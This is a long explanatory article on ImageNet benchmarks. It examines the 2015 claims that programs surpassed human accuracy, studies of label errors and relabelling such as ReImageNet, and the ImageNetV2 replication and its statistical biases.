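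AI Impacts reported results for five people who tried a public version of Karpathy's interface without training. They classified between 74% and 89% of the images correctly, with a median of 81%. They were not a random sample, and each spent as much time as they had patience for. Still, the median corresponds to an error rate of 19%, which AlexNet had already beaten in 2012.

The year programs overtook people therefore depends on which people are meant. Programs passed these untrained volunteers in 2012 and Karpathy in 2015. The 2016 winner, at 2.99%, only just reached the level he thought a group of experts could achieve, and the 2017 winner passed it with 2.25%. None of the contest's winners reached his optimistic limit of 2%. The estimates for experts are guesses by Karpathy, who knew the errors best, since the 2014 study didn't test such a group.

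### From one benchmark to "image classification"

The claim lost most of these conditions as it spread. Kaiming He and colleagues had claimed to beat the reported human level "on this visual recognition challenge". The 2024 edition of the AI Index, a widely read yearly report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), compared AI with people on nine tasks, using one benchmark for each. AI Index's *Technical Performance* (2024) includes "image classification in 2015" in its list of human baselines that AI had surpassed. The summary in Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* was somewhat more qualified, describing AI as ahead of people on several benchmarks, including some in image classification, but behind on harder tasks such as visual commonsense.

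New Atlas, a technology news site, wrote that AI had surpassed "us" in image classification in 2015. Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, found the same claim in a Nature News article and traced it back through the AI Index to the 2015 results. The claim continued to appear after the Index's 2024 edition. The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption* (2025) reproduced a chart covering 2012 to 2024 that sets the human baseline at 100% and shows AI above that baseline in image classification, among other areas.

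The AI Index's claim was literally correct, since the reported human error rate was 5.1% and a program scored 4.94%. But the 2015 comparison used one trained labeller and one image collection, and the margin was about two photographs. A reader who knows only that AI passed the human baseline for image classification will probably assume that the comparison involved a sizeable group of people, a range of image collections and a clear margin.

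Comparing the baseline with later scores can also mislead readers. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* gives the best ImageNet accuracy as 91% for 2021, with a gain of only 0.1 points in 2022. These must be top-1 figures, because the 2017 winner already scored above 97% on the top-5 measure. Karpathy's 94.9% is a top-5 score, and neither he nor A2 took a top-1 test, so his higher figure does not show that he was more accurate than the programs of 2022.

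### Five labellers and one guess

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues ran a much more thorough comparison. Five people each labelled 2,000 images, giving one answer per image. The researchers scored the answers by multi-label accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it matches any label that reviewers accepted for that image.

The researchers designed the training around the human errors that Karpathy had described:

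- For similar breeds and species, the labellers practised on sets that contained only dogs, or only monkeys, or only insects, and learned at once whether each answer was right. They discussed the differences as a group, drew on information from the American Kennel Club and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience.
- To help with forgotten classes, the interface let them search for a class or browse a diagram of how the classes relate.
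- In place of 13 example photographs per class, they had 100.

The labellers also wrote a guide to telling similar classes apart, with detailed entries for 431 classes, and could consult it during the test. They practised on a pool of 3,000 validation images and then took the test over 28 days in December 2019 and January 2020. The median time per image was 26 seconds, but some images took up to 40 minutes. The typical labeller spent 36 hours on the whole test.

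Half of the test images came from ImageNet's validation set, and the other half came from ImageNetV2, a second test set. A group including several of the same researchers had collected ImageNetV2, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. The table gives multi-label accuracy in per cent. The "objects" columns cover the 590 classes that are not animals or other organisms.

| | ImageNet, all | ImageNetV2, all | ImageNet, objects | ImageNetV2, objects |
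|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes (best model) | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Human A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Human B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Human C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Human D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Human E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

On the ordinary ImageNet images, the best person, Human E, beat the best model by only 1.8 points, or 18 images in 1,000. An image-by-image test gives a probability of 0.037 for a gap at least this large if the two were equally accurate. This is fairly weak evidence that E was more accurate, because the researchers picked E, the best of five people, after seeing the scores. Two of the five, A and B, did worse than the best model. Shankar and colleagues described the latest models as on par with their best labeller.

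The researchers also concluded that all five people were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the models of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. The five had better training than the labellers in Karpathy's test and were scored by a different rule, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. It does show that whether the 2015 programs beat people depended on how much help the people got and how the researchers marked the answers.

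People still had trouble with animals. All five labellers misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. On the object classes, even A, the weakest labeller overall, scored 2 points higher than the best model. C reached 99.1%, or about five errors in the roughly 590 object images. The models did not do better on objects, and the best one did slightly worse on them than on the full set. Of the 27 images that all 72 models in the study got wrong, 19 belonged to object classes, including a cup and a nail.

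The labellers also seem to have known which images were hard for them. They labelled roughly three-quarters of the images in a minute or less, and on those from the ImageNet half they scored between 97.6% and 99.5%, compared with 96.2% for the best model. A person's overall average therefore combines near-perfect accuracy on most images with long and often unsuccessful work on a few, many of them of dogs, whereas a model does the same amount of computation for every image.

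### The second set of photographs

People and models differed most clearly when the images changed. All the models in the study lost between 5 and 8 points on ImageNetV2, while each of the five people scored within 1 point of their ImageNet result. The people lost about half a point on average. With 1,000 images per set, the study could easily have missed a loss of a point or so for any one person, but not a loss as large as the models'.

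On the new images, all five people scored higher than the best model. A's lead of 1.5 points may be chance, but the researchers calculated a probability of 0.0002 that chance alone would produce a lead as large as B's. The best model had trained on a billion Instagram photographs as well as ImageNet, so a lack of data does not obviously explain its lower score. The people had practised only on images from the original validation set, not on ImageNetV2. Researchers usually check and compare models on images from the original set too.

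This matters for the 2015 comparison because all its images were of the kind the program had trained on, which gave the program an advantage that a person mostly lacks. The 2020 results suggest that on a second test with slightly different photographs, Karpathy would have kept his accuracy and the Microsoft program would have lost several points. Nobody ran that test in 2015, so this remains an inference.

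The 2020 study also had weaknesses. All five labellers had co-written the paper and knew what the study was about. The researchers explained that outsiders would have been hard to recruit for such a long task. A, B and C had also reviewed all the test images and their labels while preparing the list of acceptable answers. They may have remembered some images, even though they then avoided them for six months. D and E had never seen the images, and E was the best labeller on the ImageNet half, so memory cannot account for the main result.

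A less obvious problem is that the labellers helped decide which answers were correct. After the test, all five reviewed the answers of people and models together and added labels to 531 images. They could not look up their own answers, and the researchers mixed in random model predictions to hide the source of each answer. But the reviewers had written the guide they used in the test. On ambiguous images, a labeller who followed the guide would tend to agree with reviewers who followed it too, whereas models had learned their distinctions from the original labels. This could have raised the human scores a little, but it is less likely to explain the stable scores across the two test sets, because the same people reviewed both in the same way.

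A more recent study, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), examined multimodal models, which are language models that also take images as input and answer in text. Annotators took a second look at 2,972 difficult ImageNet images that people had already relabelled. According to the supplement, they saw four answers in random order without knowing the source of each: the original label, the revised label, and the predictions of GPT-4o and another model. Before this second look, GPT-4o had agreed with the revised labels on only about 34% of the images. In about half of the difficult cases, the annotators confirmed GPT-4o's answer or added parts of it to their own. The study did not measure a human error rate, but for images like these, such a rate would depend heavily on whether the people who set the correct answers had seen the model's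 suggestions first.

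## Relabelling the test images: what counts as a correct answer

In 2020 the best classifiers still disagreed with the official label on about 11% of ImageNet's validation images. The benchmark counts every disagreement as the classifier's error, but the label may be wrong, or may name only one of several objects in the picture. Researchers have since rechecked the images several times to find out, and each time they first had to decide what counts as a correct answer.

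### A question that invites a yes

Most of the faults come from the way ImageNet's creators collected labels. They searched for a term, such as "American Staffordshire terrier", and asked workers only to accept or reject it as the label for each picture the search returned. The workers did not know what the other classes were, so someone who saw a similar terrier had little reason to reject the label.

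*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the form of the question affects workers' answers. The team took ten validation images from each class, 10,000 in all, and collected about 14 possible labels for each image by adding the top five guesses of ten models to the official label. Workers first judged each label on its own, as in ImageNet's original labelling. For nearly 40% of the images, they accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. Even when an image showed a single object, they often accepted as many as ten classes.

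Other workers then saw the most popular labels side by side, chose one for each object and picked out the main object. They accepted far fewer labels than workers had in the earlier step. They found objects from at least two classes in 2,156 of the images, and in 650 of these, most workers chose a main object other than the officially labelled one. Across all 10,000 images, the workers' main label matched the official one only about 80% of the time. Some of the mismatches must be the new workers' mistakes, since they were not experts on dog breeds either.

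Duplicate photographs show the same problem without any new labelling. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found exact copies of 797 validation images in the training set, and every copy had a different label from the original. Apparently ImageNet's creators had removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. Of the 331 training copies that the researchers could check against a list of acceptable labels, 219 had a label on the list. In those cases both labels may well be right, and the label a photograph got depended on which search had found it.

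Some classes are also hard to tell apart in principle. Tsipras and colleagues found that the original workers had received overlapping Wikipedia links for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer". *Bugs in the Data* (2022), which reviewed the 269 wild-animal classes with the help of expert ecologists, listed 11.5% of them as unclearly defined and 11.9% as overlapping.

### How many labels are wrong

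The contest's organisers checked 1,500 test labels by hand and found 99.7% correct. Later estimates of the error rate range from 6% to 20%, and much of that variation depends on what the researchers counted as an error.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a 50-layer residual network to find suspicious labels. For each image, they took the probability the network gave the official class and subtracted the highest probability it gave any other class. An image labelled "tiger" would score −0.75 if the network gave "tiger" 0.05 and "cheetah" 0.80. They flagged the 5,440 images with the lowest scores and showed each to five Mechanical Turk workers, who could choose the official label, the network's label, both or neither.

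"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" (2021) reports 2,916 label errors in ImageNet's validation set, or 5.8% of its images. Crowd workers compared the official label of each suspect image with the label a neural network predicted. In 1,428 cases most workers preferred the network's label, in 293 most saw neither object, and in 598 they reached no majority. In the other 597 most saw both objects, so the official label was incomplete rather than wrong.

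Experts then checked a sample that included 1,000 images the method had not flagged and found fault with 16% of them, which raised the estimate for the whole set to about 20%. More than half of the new faults were again pictures that showed both objects. Excluding such pictures, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of the official labels are wrong (28.3% of the flagged images and 6.9% of the rest).

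Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had already relabelled the full validation set using a different method. They gathered proposed labels from 19 models, then used 256 expert-labelled images to pick six models whose proposals included 97% of the correct labels. They kept the official label where the models all agreed with it. Five people rated each of the remaining 24,889 images, judging up to eight proposed labels at once. For images of animals, the researchers counted the official label as a sixth rating, because non-experts often misidentify animals.

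The relabelling produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 images because they had no label. The official label was acceptable for 90.0% of the rest, so two quite different methods suggest that roughly one label in ten is wrong. The organisers' figure is probably much lower because they asked whether the official label seemed right, and people accept a label more readily than they would choose it from several similar classes.

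### Starting again from scratch

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) describes ReImageNet, the most thorough relabelling so far. Seven people trained by the researchers went through all 50,000 validation images, working on groups of related classes. Before labelling a class, they looked through its pictures and wrote a definition to fit them, because the official names often don't. The class "tiger cat", for example, contains striped house cats, tigers and small wild cats called oncillas.

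The annotators then drew a box around each object that belonged to any of the 1,000 classes. Their software suggested boxes and showed another model's top 20 predictions, with example pictures. Some animals took more research to identify. A reverse image search traced one photo labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the annotators relabelled it as a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same.

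The people relabelling the images first tried to label every object. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from the scene, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The labellers then switched to labelling whatever stood out at first sight.

| What the picture shows | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class, official label right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One class, official label wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
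| Several classes, official label among them | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several classes, official label not among them | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No object from any of the 1,000 classes | 1,886 | 3.8% |

Volkov and colleagues report that about 12% of the official labels are wrong. These 6,036 images include 1,886 (3.8% of the full set) for which no label on the list would have been right. They found several valid labels for 33.3% of images, compared with 14.9% for Beyer's group and 21.6% for Tsipras's. The photographs are the same, so the difference comes from the instructions and methods. Volkov's group attributes the difference to its early attempt to label everything.

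These numbers may still change, though the researchers expect only minor corrections as the annotators recheck the images using the final rules. In this second pass, suggestions from multimodal models help the annotators find missed objects but could also bias the labels towards those models' answers. None of the annotators is a wildlife expert, and a mistake in a class definition would affect every image of that class.

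### The same models under new labels

The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent on the 48,114 images that show at least one valid class. Under the new labels, any class valid for the image counts as correct. The supervised models were trained on images with class labels, and the SigLIP models on images paired with text.

| Model | Kind | Official labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
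| EVA-02 | supervised | 91.33 | 91.38 | +0.05 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | supervised | 89.82 | 90.52 | +0.70 |
| EfficientNetV2 | supervised | 87.07 | 88.23 | +1.16 |
| SigLIP 2 giant | image and text | 86.74 | 88.99 | +2.25 |
| SigLIP 2 | image and text | 85.82 | 88.43 | +2.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal | 72.54 | 77.64 | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal | 70.95 | 77.04 | +6.09 |

The multimodal models gained most, and the best supervised model gained almost nothing. Volkov and colleagues conclude that models that rely less on labelled training images are more sensitive to the quality of the test labels. A supervised model has learned from images labelled by the same process, so it can match some of the errors in the official test labels.

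The two columns, however, use different scoring rules. Under the official labels a model has to name one particular object, while under the new ones it can name any of several on a third of the images, so GPT-5.4's five-point gain combines better labels with a more lenient rule. On the images with several valid classes, EVA-02 scores 91.1% if any of them counts, but only 58.8% if the answer has to be the largest object. ReImageNet also leaves out images without a valid class, whereas Kisel and colleagues, in the same group's earlier work on 625 classes, counted every answer to them as correct, which gave each model 4.3 points regardless of its answers.

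Scores also vary between sets of multi-label annotations. The next table uses each group's own labels and leaves out images to which that group gave no label.

| Source of the labels | Images scored | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 50,000 | 90.7 | 71.3 |
| Beyer and colleagues | 46,837 | 91.4 | 77.5 |
| Shankar and colleagues | 19,549 | 96.3 | 78.2 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 9,684 | 84.7 | 73.9 |
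| Volkov and colleagues | 48,114 | 91.4 | 77.6 |

EVA-02's accuracy ranges from 84.7% to 96.3% depending on the label set, although its accuracy on the official labels is almost the same for each set's images. It does worst on the labels from Tsipras's group, probably because non-expert workers chose them, and a model that correctly names a rare breed is marked wrong if the workers picked another. EVA-02 beats GPT-5.4 on every label set, by 11 to 18 percentage points.

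ReImageNet also labels how an object appears in an image. On 410 single-class images that show a toy, drawing or other likeness, EfficientNetV2 scored 9.8 points below its average for single-class images, and GPT-5.4 only 2.3 below. On 284 images where a person has to read text to identify the object, EfficientNetV2 scored 6.7 points below its average and Qwen3-VL scored 15.6 above.

### Objects cut out of their pictures

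The new labels come with boxes, so Volkov and colleagues could test models on single objects. They cut out 96,051 tight crops, each covering a third of the picture on average. They also made 38,628 wider crops, each extending as far as possible without touching another labelled object and covering 82% of the picture on average.

| Accuracy in per cent | Whole image | Largest object | All tight crops | Wider crops |
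|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4 | 80.6 | 58.0 | 77.8 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.3 | 79.6 | 63.7 | 76.7 |
| SigLIP 2 giant | 89.0 | 82.2 | 71.4 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 4 (multimodal) | 75.4 | 69.8 | 59.7 | 65.8 |

EVA-02 loses 33 points on the tight crops. The paper's conclusion attributes such losses to the missing scene, but the test also changes other things. Supervised models were trained on whole photographs, so a small object enlarged to fill the frame is unfamiliar to them. Volkov's group itself considers this a likely cause. The scoring is stricter, because naming a different object in the original picture no longer counts. Cluttered photographs also supply many crops, mostly of minor objects. The missing scene is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since EVA-02 loses almost 14 points even on the wider crops, which keep most of the surroundings.

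The comparison between models is more informative, because all of them were tested on the same crops. EVA-02 leads SigLIP 2 giant by 2.4 points on whole images but trails it by 13.5 points on the tight crops. Its lead on ImageNet therefore depends on being tested on the kind of photograph it was trained on.

### Errors in the derived test sets

Several later test sets use ImageNet's classes with new pictures, and Volkov and colleagues estimated how many of their labels are wrong without relabelling them. They used images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 giant give the same answer. On ImageNet, judged by the new labels, this shared answer is wrong 4.74% of the time. On ImageNetV2, it differs from the label 11.15% of the time. If the two models make shared mistakes equally often on both sets, the extra 6.41 percentage points must come from wrong labels, which would be 436 of the 6,801 images on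 which the models agree.

The same calculation gives 433 wrong labels among the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A, 2,861 among the 50,889 of ImageNet-Sketch and 436 among the 18,574 of ObjectNet. Volkov's group calls these lower bounds, but that depends on the assumption about shared mistakes. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions. Two models could easily share more mistakes on such pictures even if every label were right. The estimate for ImageNetV2 is more believable because that dataset was built by following the original procedure.

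### What one more point can mean

A model that gains one percentage point of accuracy matches the given label on 500 more validation images. It may have recognised more objects, or it may have become better at predicting which label a picture received.

Beyer and colleagues found signs of the latter. They calculated how often a classifier would match the official label if it knew all the acceptable labels and picked one at random. For "desktop computer" the rate is about 30%, because most of these pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two leading models scored 71%. Part of the difference could come from choosing the most prominent object, since a photograph found by searching for desktop computers probably shows one prominently. But Tsipras and colleagues found that models beat random choice even on pictures where most people considered a different object the main one. In pictures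 labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, people tended to choose the military uniform, while the models still predicted the helmet.

ReImageNet's figures give a minimum for how many wrong labels EVA-02 reproduced. The official label is wrong on 4,150 of the images that show a valid class. EVA-02 matched the official label on about 43,940 images, but it gave a valid answer on only about 42,570 of those with a correct official label. At least 1,370 of its matches must therefore be to wrong labels, about a third of all the wrong ones. The same calculation does not show that GPT-5.4 reproduced any. Some of EVA-02's matches to wrong labels may come from confusion between similar classes, as when a model and a search engine both mistake a sidewinder for a viper.

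Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on the 1,428 images with a clear correction. NASNet, the best on the official labels, dropped to 29th on the corrected ones, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. However, a ResNet-50 had proposed the corrected labels, which favours similar networks and weakens this evidence. Over the whole validation set, correcting the labels left the ranking largely unchanged.

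There is also good evidence that models really improved. When Beyer and colleagues asked people to judge models' apparent mistakes, the number of clear mistakes fell steadily as accuracy rose. Vasudevan and colleagues looked more closely at a model with 89.5% top-1 accuracy, which seemed to make 676 mistakes on 20,000 images with multi-label annotations. Five reviewers debated these mistakes. In one case, they identified a yellow car as a taxi by recognising a bridge in the background and looking up that city's taxis. After the review, 378 mistakes remained. About 40% of these were obvious, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. In most of the others, the model confused similar classes.

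A second model, with 90.9% top-1 accuracy, still had 249 mistakes after the same kind of review. On the 1,000 images from the 2020 human test, it scored 98.6% and the best person scored 97.4%, though that person did slightly better on objects (99.0% against 98.8%).

The second of these two models scored 1.4 points higher on the official labels, but its rate of confirmed mistakes was only 0.6 points lower, which suggests that a bit less than half of the gain was real. Beyer and colleagues compared many models and found a similar ratio among the more accurate half, where each extra point on the official labels went with 0.51 points on their new ones, compared with 0.86 among the less accurate half. Both estimates may overstate the real gain, because a review that starts from images where models disagree with the official label cannot find wrong labels that the models repeat.

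Errors in the training labels can also lower a network's accuracy. Beyer and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels disagreed with a strong model's predictions, and let the network give several answers per image. After 900 passes through the data, a 50-layer residual network trained this way scored 84.1% on their new labels, compared with 81.6% after ordinary training with the same number of passes. Ordinary training with only 270 passes had reached 82.9%, which suggests that the network learned some of the label errors during the longer training.

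When two models score near 90%, a one-point difference may not show which is better. EfficientNetV2 is 1.25 points ahead of the smaller SigLIP 2 on the official labels but 0.2 points behind it on ReImageNet's labels. The more lenient scoring does not explain the reversal, because SigLIP 2 is also ahead on the images that have only one valid label.

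## ImageNetV2: building the test set a second time

Researchers had been reusing the same 50,000 validation images since 2012, which would be a problem even if every label were correct. A team designing a network tries many versions, scores each on these images and keeps the best one. Part of that version's lead is luck with these particular images and won't carry over to others. Researchers call it adaptive overfitting when scores are inflated by repeatedly using the same test set to choose between models. If this had built up over the years, some of the progress measured on ImageNet would not extend to new photographs.

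It is common to tune models on the same images used to test them. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, point out that the official example code for PyTorch, a popular programming library, checks a network on the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the version that scored highest. The code for several well-known models labels these images the "test" set.

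Picking the best of many model versions inflates the score only slightly on a test set this large. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 50,000 images is about 0.18 percentage points. Someone who tested a million equally good versions, all planned in advance, could expect the highest score to be about 0.9 points too high. The risk is greater when each new version builds on the scores of earlier ones, because many small chance gains can then add up.

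### Baidu's 200 submissions

The contest's test set was better protected, because its labels were secret and the organisers allowed each team only two submissions a week. In May 2015 a team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported a top-5 error of 4.58% on it, lower than Google's 4.82% and Microsoft's 4.94%. In *Deep Image*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015) called this the best result to date and better than human performance.

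On 19 May 2015, ImageNet announced that one group had got round the submission limit by creating several accounts. On 2 June it named Baidu, whose team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The rules would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

The organisers said this could give a team an advantage in two ways. The team could submit many nearly identical programs and report the one that happened to do best, or it could use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further. They asked Baidu to stay away from the server and the contest for 12 months. Ren Wu apologised on the team's behalf for what he called a mistake, and the team added a note to its paper.

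The first advantage was probably small. With 100,000 test images and an error rate of 4.58%, the standard error is 0.07 points, so the luckiest of 200 equally good, unrelated programs would look about 0.18 points better than it was. Versions of one system mostly fail on the same images, so the likely gain is even smaller. The second advantage is harder to estimate. Baidu led Google by only 0.24 points, so the breach cast doubt on who was ahead. But it could hardly explain why all three companies' error rates were so far below the 6.7% of 2014.

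### Collecting 10,000 new photographs

The limits on the test server did not apply to the validation images, which anyone could use as often as they liked. The obvious check was to test existing models on new photographs of the same kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2 for this purpose by repeating the steps that had produced the validation images (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

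The original images came almost entirely from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, so the researchers searched Flickr for the same WordNet terms. They looked for pictures taken and uploaded in the year after July 2012, when the contest data came out, and added a second year for classes with too few good pictures. They avoided ImageNet's own collection period because ImageNet might already have taken the best pictures from those years, although using later pictures meant that what people photographed could have changed. They also sorted the results by date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might rely on a model trained on ImageNet, which would favour pictures that such models classify easily.

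The searches produced 208,145 candidates. Mechanical Turk workers saw them in grids of 48 with instructions close to the original ones, and at least ten workers judged each picture. Every grid also contained a few of the old validation images, so the researchers could compare how the same workers judged old and new pictures. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who confirm that it shows the given class.

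Selection frequencies vary a lot by class. Most workers agreed on the African elephant, but many took the class "nail", which means the metal kind, to mean fingernails. The researchers therefore sorted each class's old images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images per class in the same proportions. If four in ten old goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones would too.

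Finally, Recht's group reviewed the pictures by hand, replacing wrong ones and near-duplicates, and needed 33 rounds to reach a point where nothing changed. In one round, about half of the "great white sharks" were statues or museum models, far more than in the old set, so the researchers swapped some for live sharks. This review raised a 50-layer residual network's accuracy by about 4 points, so it cannot explain why the new set was harder.

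### Three parts of a drop in accuracy

Let A(S) be a model's accuracy on the old images and A(S′) its accuracy on the new ones. A(D) is the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of photographs from the process that produced the old set, and A(D′) is the same for the new process. The drop then splits into three parts:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

(Recht and colleagues write this with error rates, which only reverses the signs.)

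- The adaptivity gap, A(S) − A(D), is the amount by which tuning on the old images has inflated the old score.
- The distribution gap, A(D) − A(D′), is the effect of any systematic difference between the two collections, such as more cluttered photographs in one of them.
- The generalisation gap, A(D′) − A(S′), is chance. Nobody had tuned a model on the new images, so it depends only on which 10,000 photographs ended up in the set. In 95% of cases it is at most about 1 point.

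No one can measure A(D) or A(D′), so results from a single model can't separate the first two gaps. Recht and colleagues therefore tested more than 60 models, from early contest entries that used hand-designed features to the best networks of 2018. Later models come from a longer history of tuning on the validation images, so if tuning caused the drop, they should lose the most accuracy.

### What happened to the scores

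Every model did much worse on the new photographs. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent for six of them.

| Model | Old images | New images | Drop | Rank, old → new | New accuracy predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 → 3 | 71.8 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 → 1 | 71.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 → 21 | 66.7 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 → 44 | 62.2 |
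| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 → 64 | 42.5 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 → 65 | 18.8 |

Most drops were between 11 and 14 points. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, roughly the level of the 2013 contest winner on the old images, which Recht and colleagues describe as losing about five years of progress. Yet the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy of the neural networks quite well:

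new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 60% on the old images should score 1.11 × 60 − 20.2 = 46.4% on the new ones, a drop of 13.6 points. A model that scores 80% should get 68.6%, a drop of 11.4 points. The second model's lead grows from 20 points on the old images to 22.2 on the new ones.

Adaptive overfitting should produce the opposite. If half of the 20-point lead had come from fitting the old photographs, the lead on new ones would have shrunk to about 10 points, and the slope of the line would be well below 1. In the extreme case, the newest models would not have improved on new photographs at all.

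The argument has a gap, which Recht and colleagues acknowledge. If tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the slope would look just as it does. Another experiment of theirs speaks against this. They set aside five different groups of 50,000 training images, trained a 50-layer residual network on everything else each time, and tested it on the group it had not seen. Its top-5 accuracy was between 92.5% and 92.7% every time, against 92.5% on the validation images and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. A design fitted to the validation photographs should have done worse on the five other groups. (Designers also tune networks to learn the training images well, so these were not entirely fresh either.)

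A slope above 1 is also less surprising than it sounds. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each classifier has a skill s and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into the share of cases below it. Suppose the new images are harder on average and otherwise the same, by just enough to take a model from 80% to 68.6%. The same shift takes a model from 60% to 45.9%, which makes the slope about 1.14. The measured slope, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 1.19, is about what harder photographs would give with no adaptive overfitting at all. It shows no sign that overfitting grew over the years, though a small amount could go unnoticed.

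The group found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Experiments on CIFAR-10 take little compute, so researchers had probably tuned on it more heavily than on ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on a new test set, but the best model lost the least, dropping from 98.4% to 95.5%. The slope of new accuracy against original accuracy was 1.69.

### Photographs that more workers agreed on

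That leaves the distribution gap. To see how much the choice of photographs matters, Recht and colleagues drew two more sets of 10,000 from the same candidates. The first contained only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the second contained the ten most frequently selected images in each class.

| Set | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
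|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Ten highest per class | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

The changes are averages over the models, relative to accuracy on the old validation images. All three sets come from the same website and passed the same checks, yet accuracy varies by 14 points between them. That is about the gap between the weakest and strongest networks designed after AlexNet. Accuracy on ImageNet therefore depends heavily on how strict the organisers were about which pictures to keep, a decision people rarely think of as part of the score.

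The old validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below the matched set's 0.73. If selection frequency measures how easy an image is, the matched set should have been slightly easier, but models scored almost 12 points lower on it.

### Lucky votes

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found an explanation in the workers' votes. Ten workers' votes give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would accept a picture, and the errors in these estimates do not cancel out when researchers use them to match two datasets.

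They explain this with two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and one fair. To find fair coins that match the rigged ones, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads each time. About one fair coin in 1,024 will. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip.

The old validation images had already passed one round of voting, so most were clear examples of their class. The new candidates were raw search results, and most were poor. A raw candidate that gets eight votes out of ten may well be a mediocre picture rated by generous workers, while an old image with eight votes is more likely to be a good one that was slightly unlucky. Matching the two by votes therefore fills the new set with pictures that are, on average, less clear than old ones with the same number of votes.

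A simplified calculation in the paper shows how large the effect can be. With Engstrom and colleagues' illustrative values and n workers per picture, a share n/(n + 4) of the matched set is as clear as the old images, and the rest is no clearer than the raw candidates. The less clear share is 29% with ten workers and would be 9% with 40.

The researchers then had about 40 new workers judge each picture, with old and new images mixed in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Both figures are higher than in 2019, probably because the workers were better paid and more strictly screened. The new set's apparent lead of 2 points was gone, and it now scored 4.5 points lower than the old one. The same effect appears in the 2019 data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per picture instead of ten, the drop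 in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

They estimated in three ways how much of the drop would remain if the two sets were equally clear.

| Correction | Remaining drop, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
| Weight the new images to match the old ones on the fresh votes | 5.7 |
| The same, with a jackknife correction | 4.6 |
| Model the true selection frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

The first correction still uses a limited number of votes, so some of the original bias remains. The jackknife removes most of the bias by leaving out one vote at a time and measuring how the estimate depends on the number of votes. The last method estimates the frequencies for an unlimited number of voters. It relies on assumptions about the shape of the curves, but the three results get smaller in the expected order.

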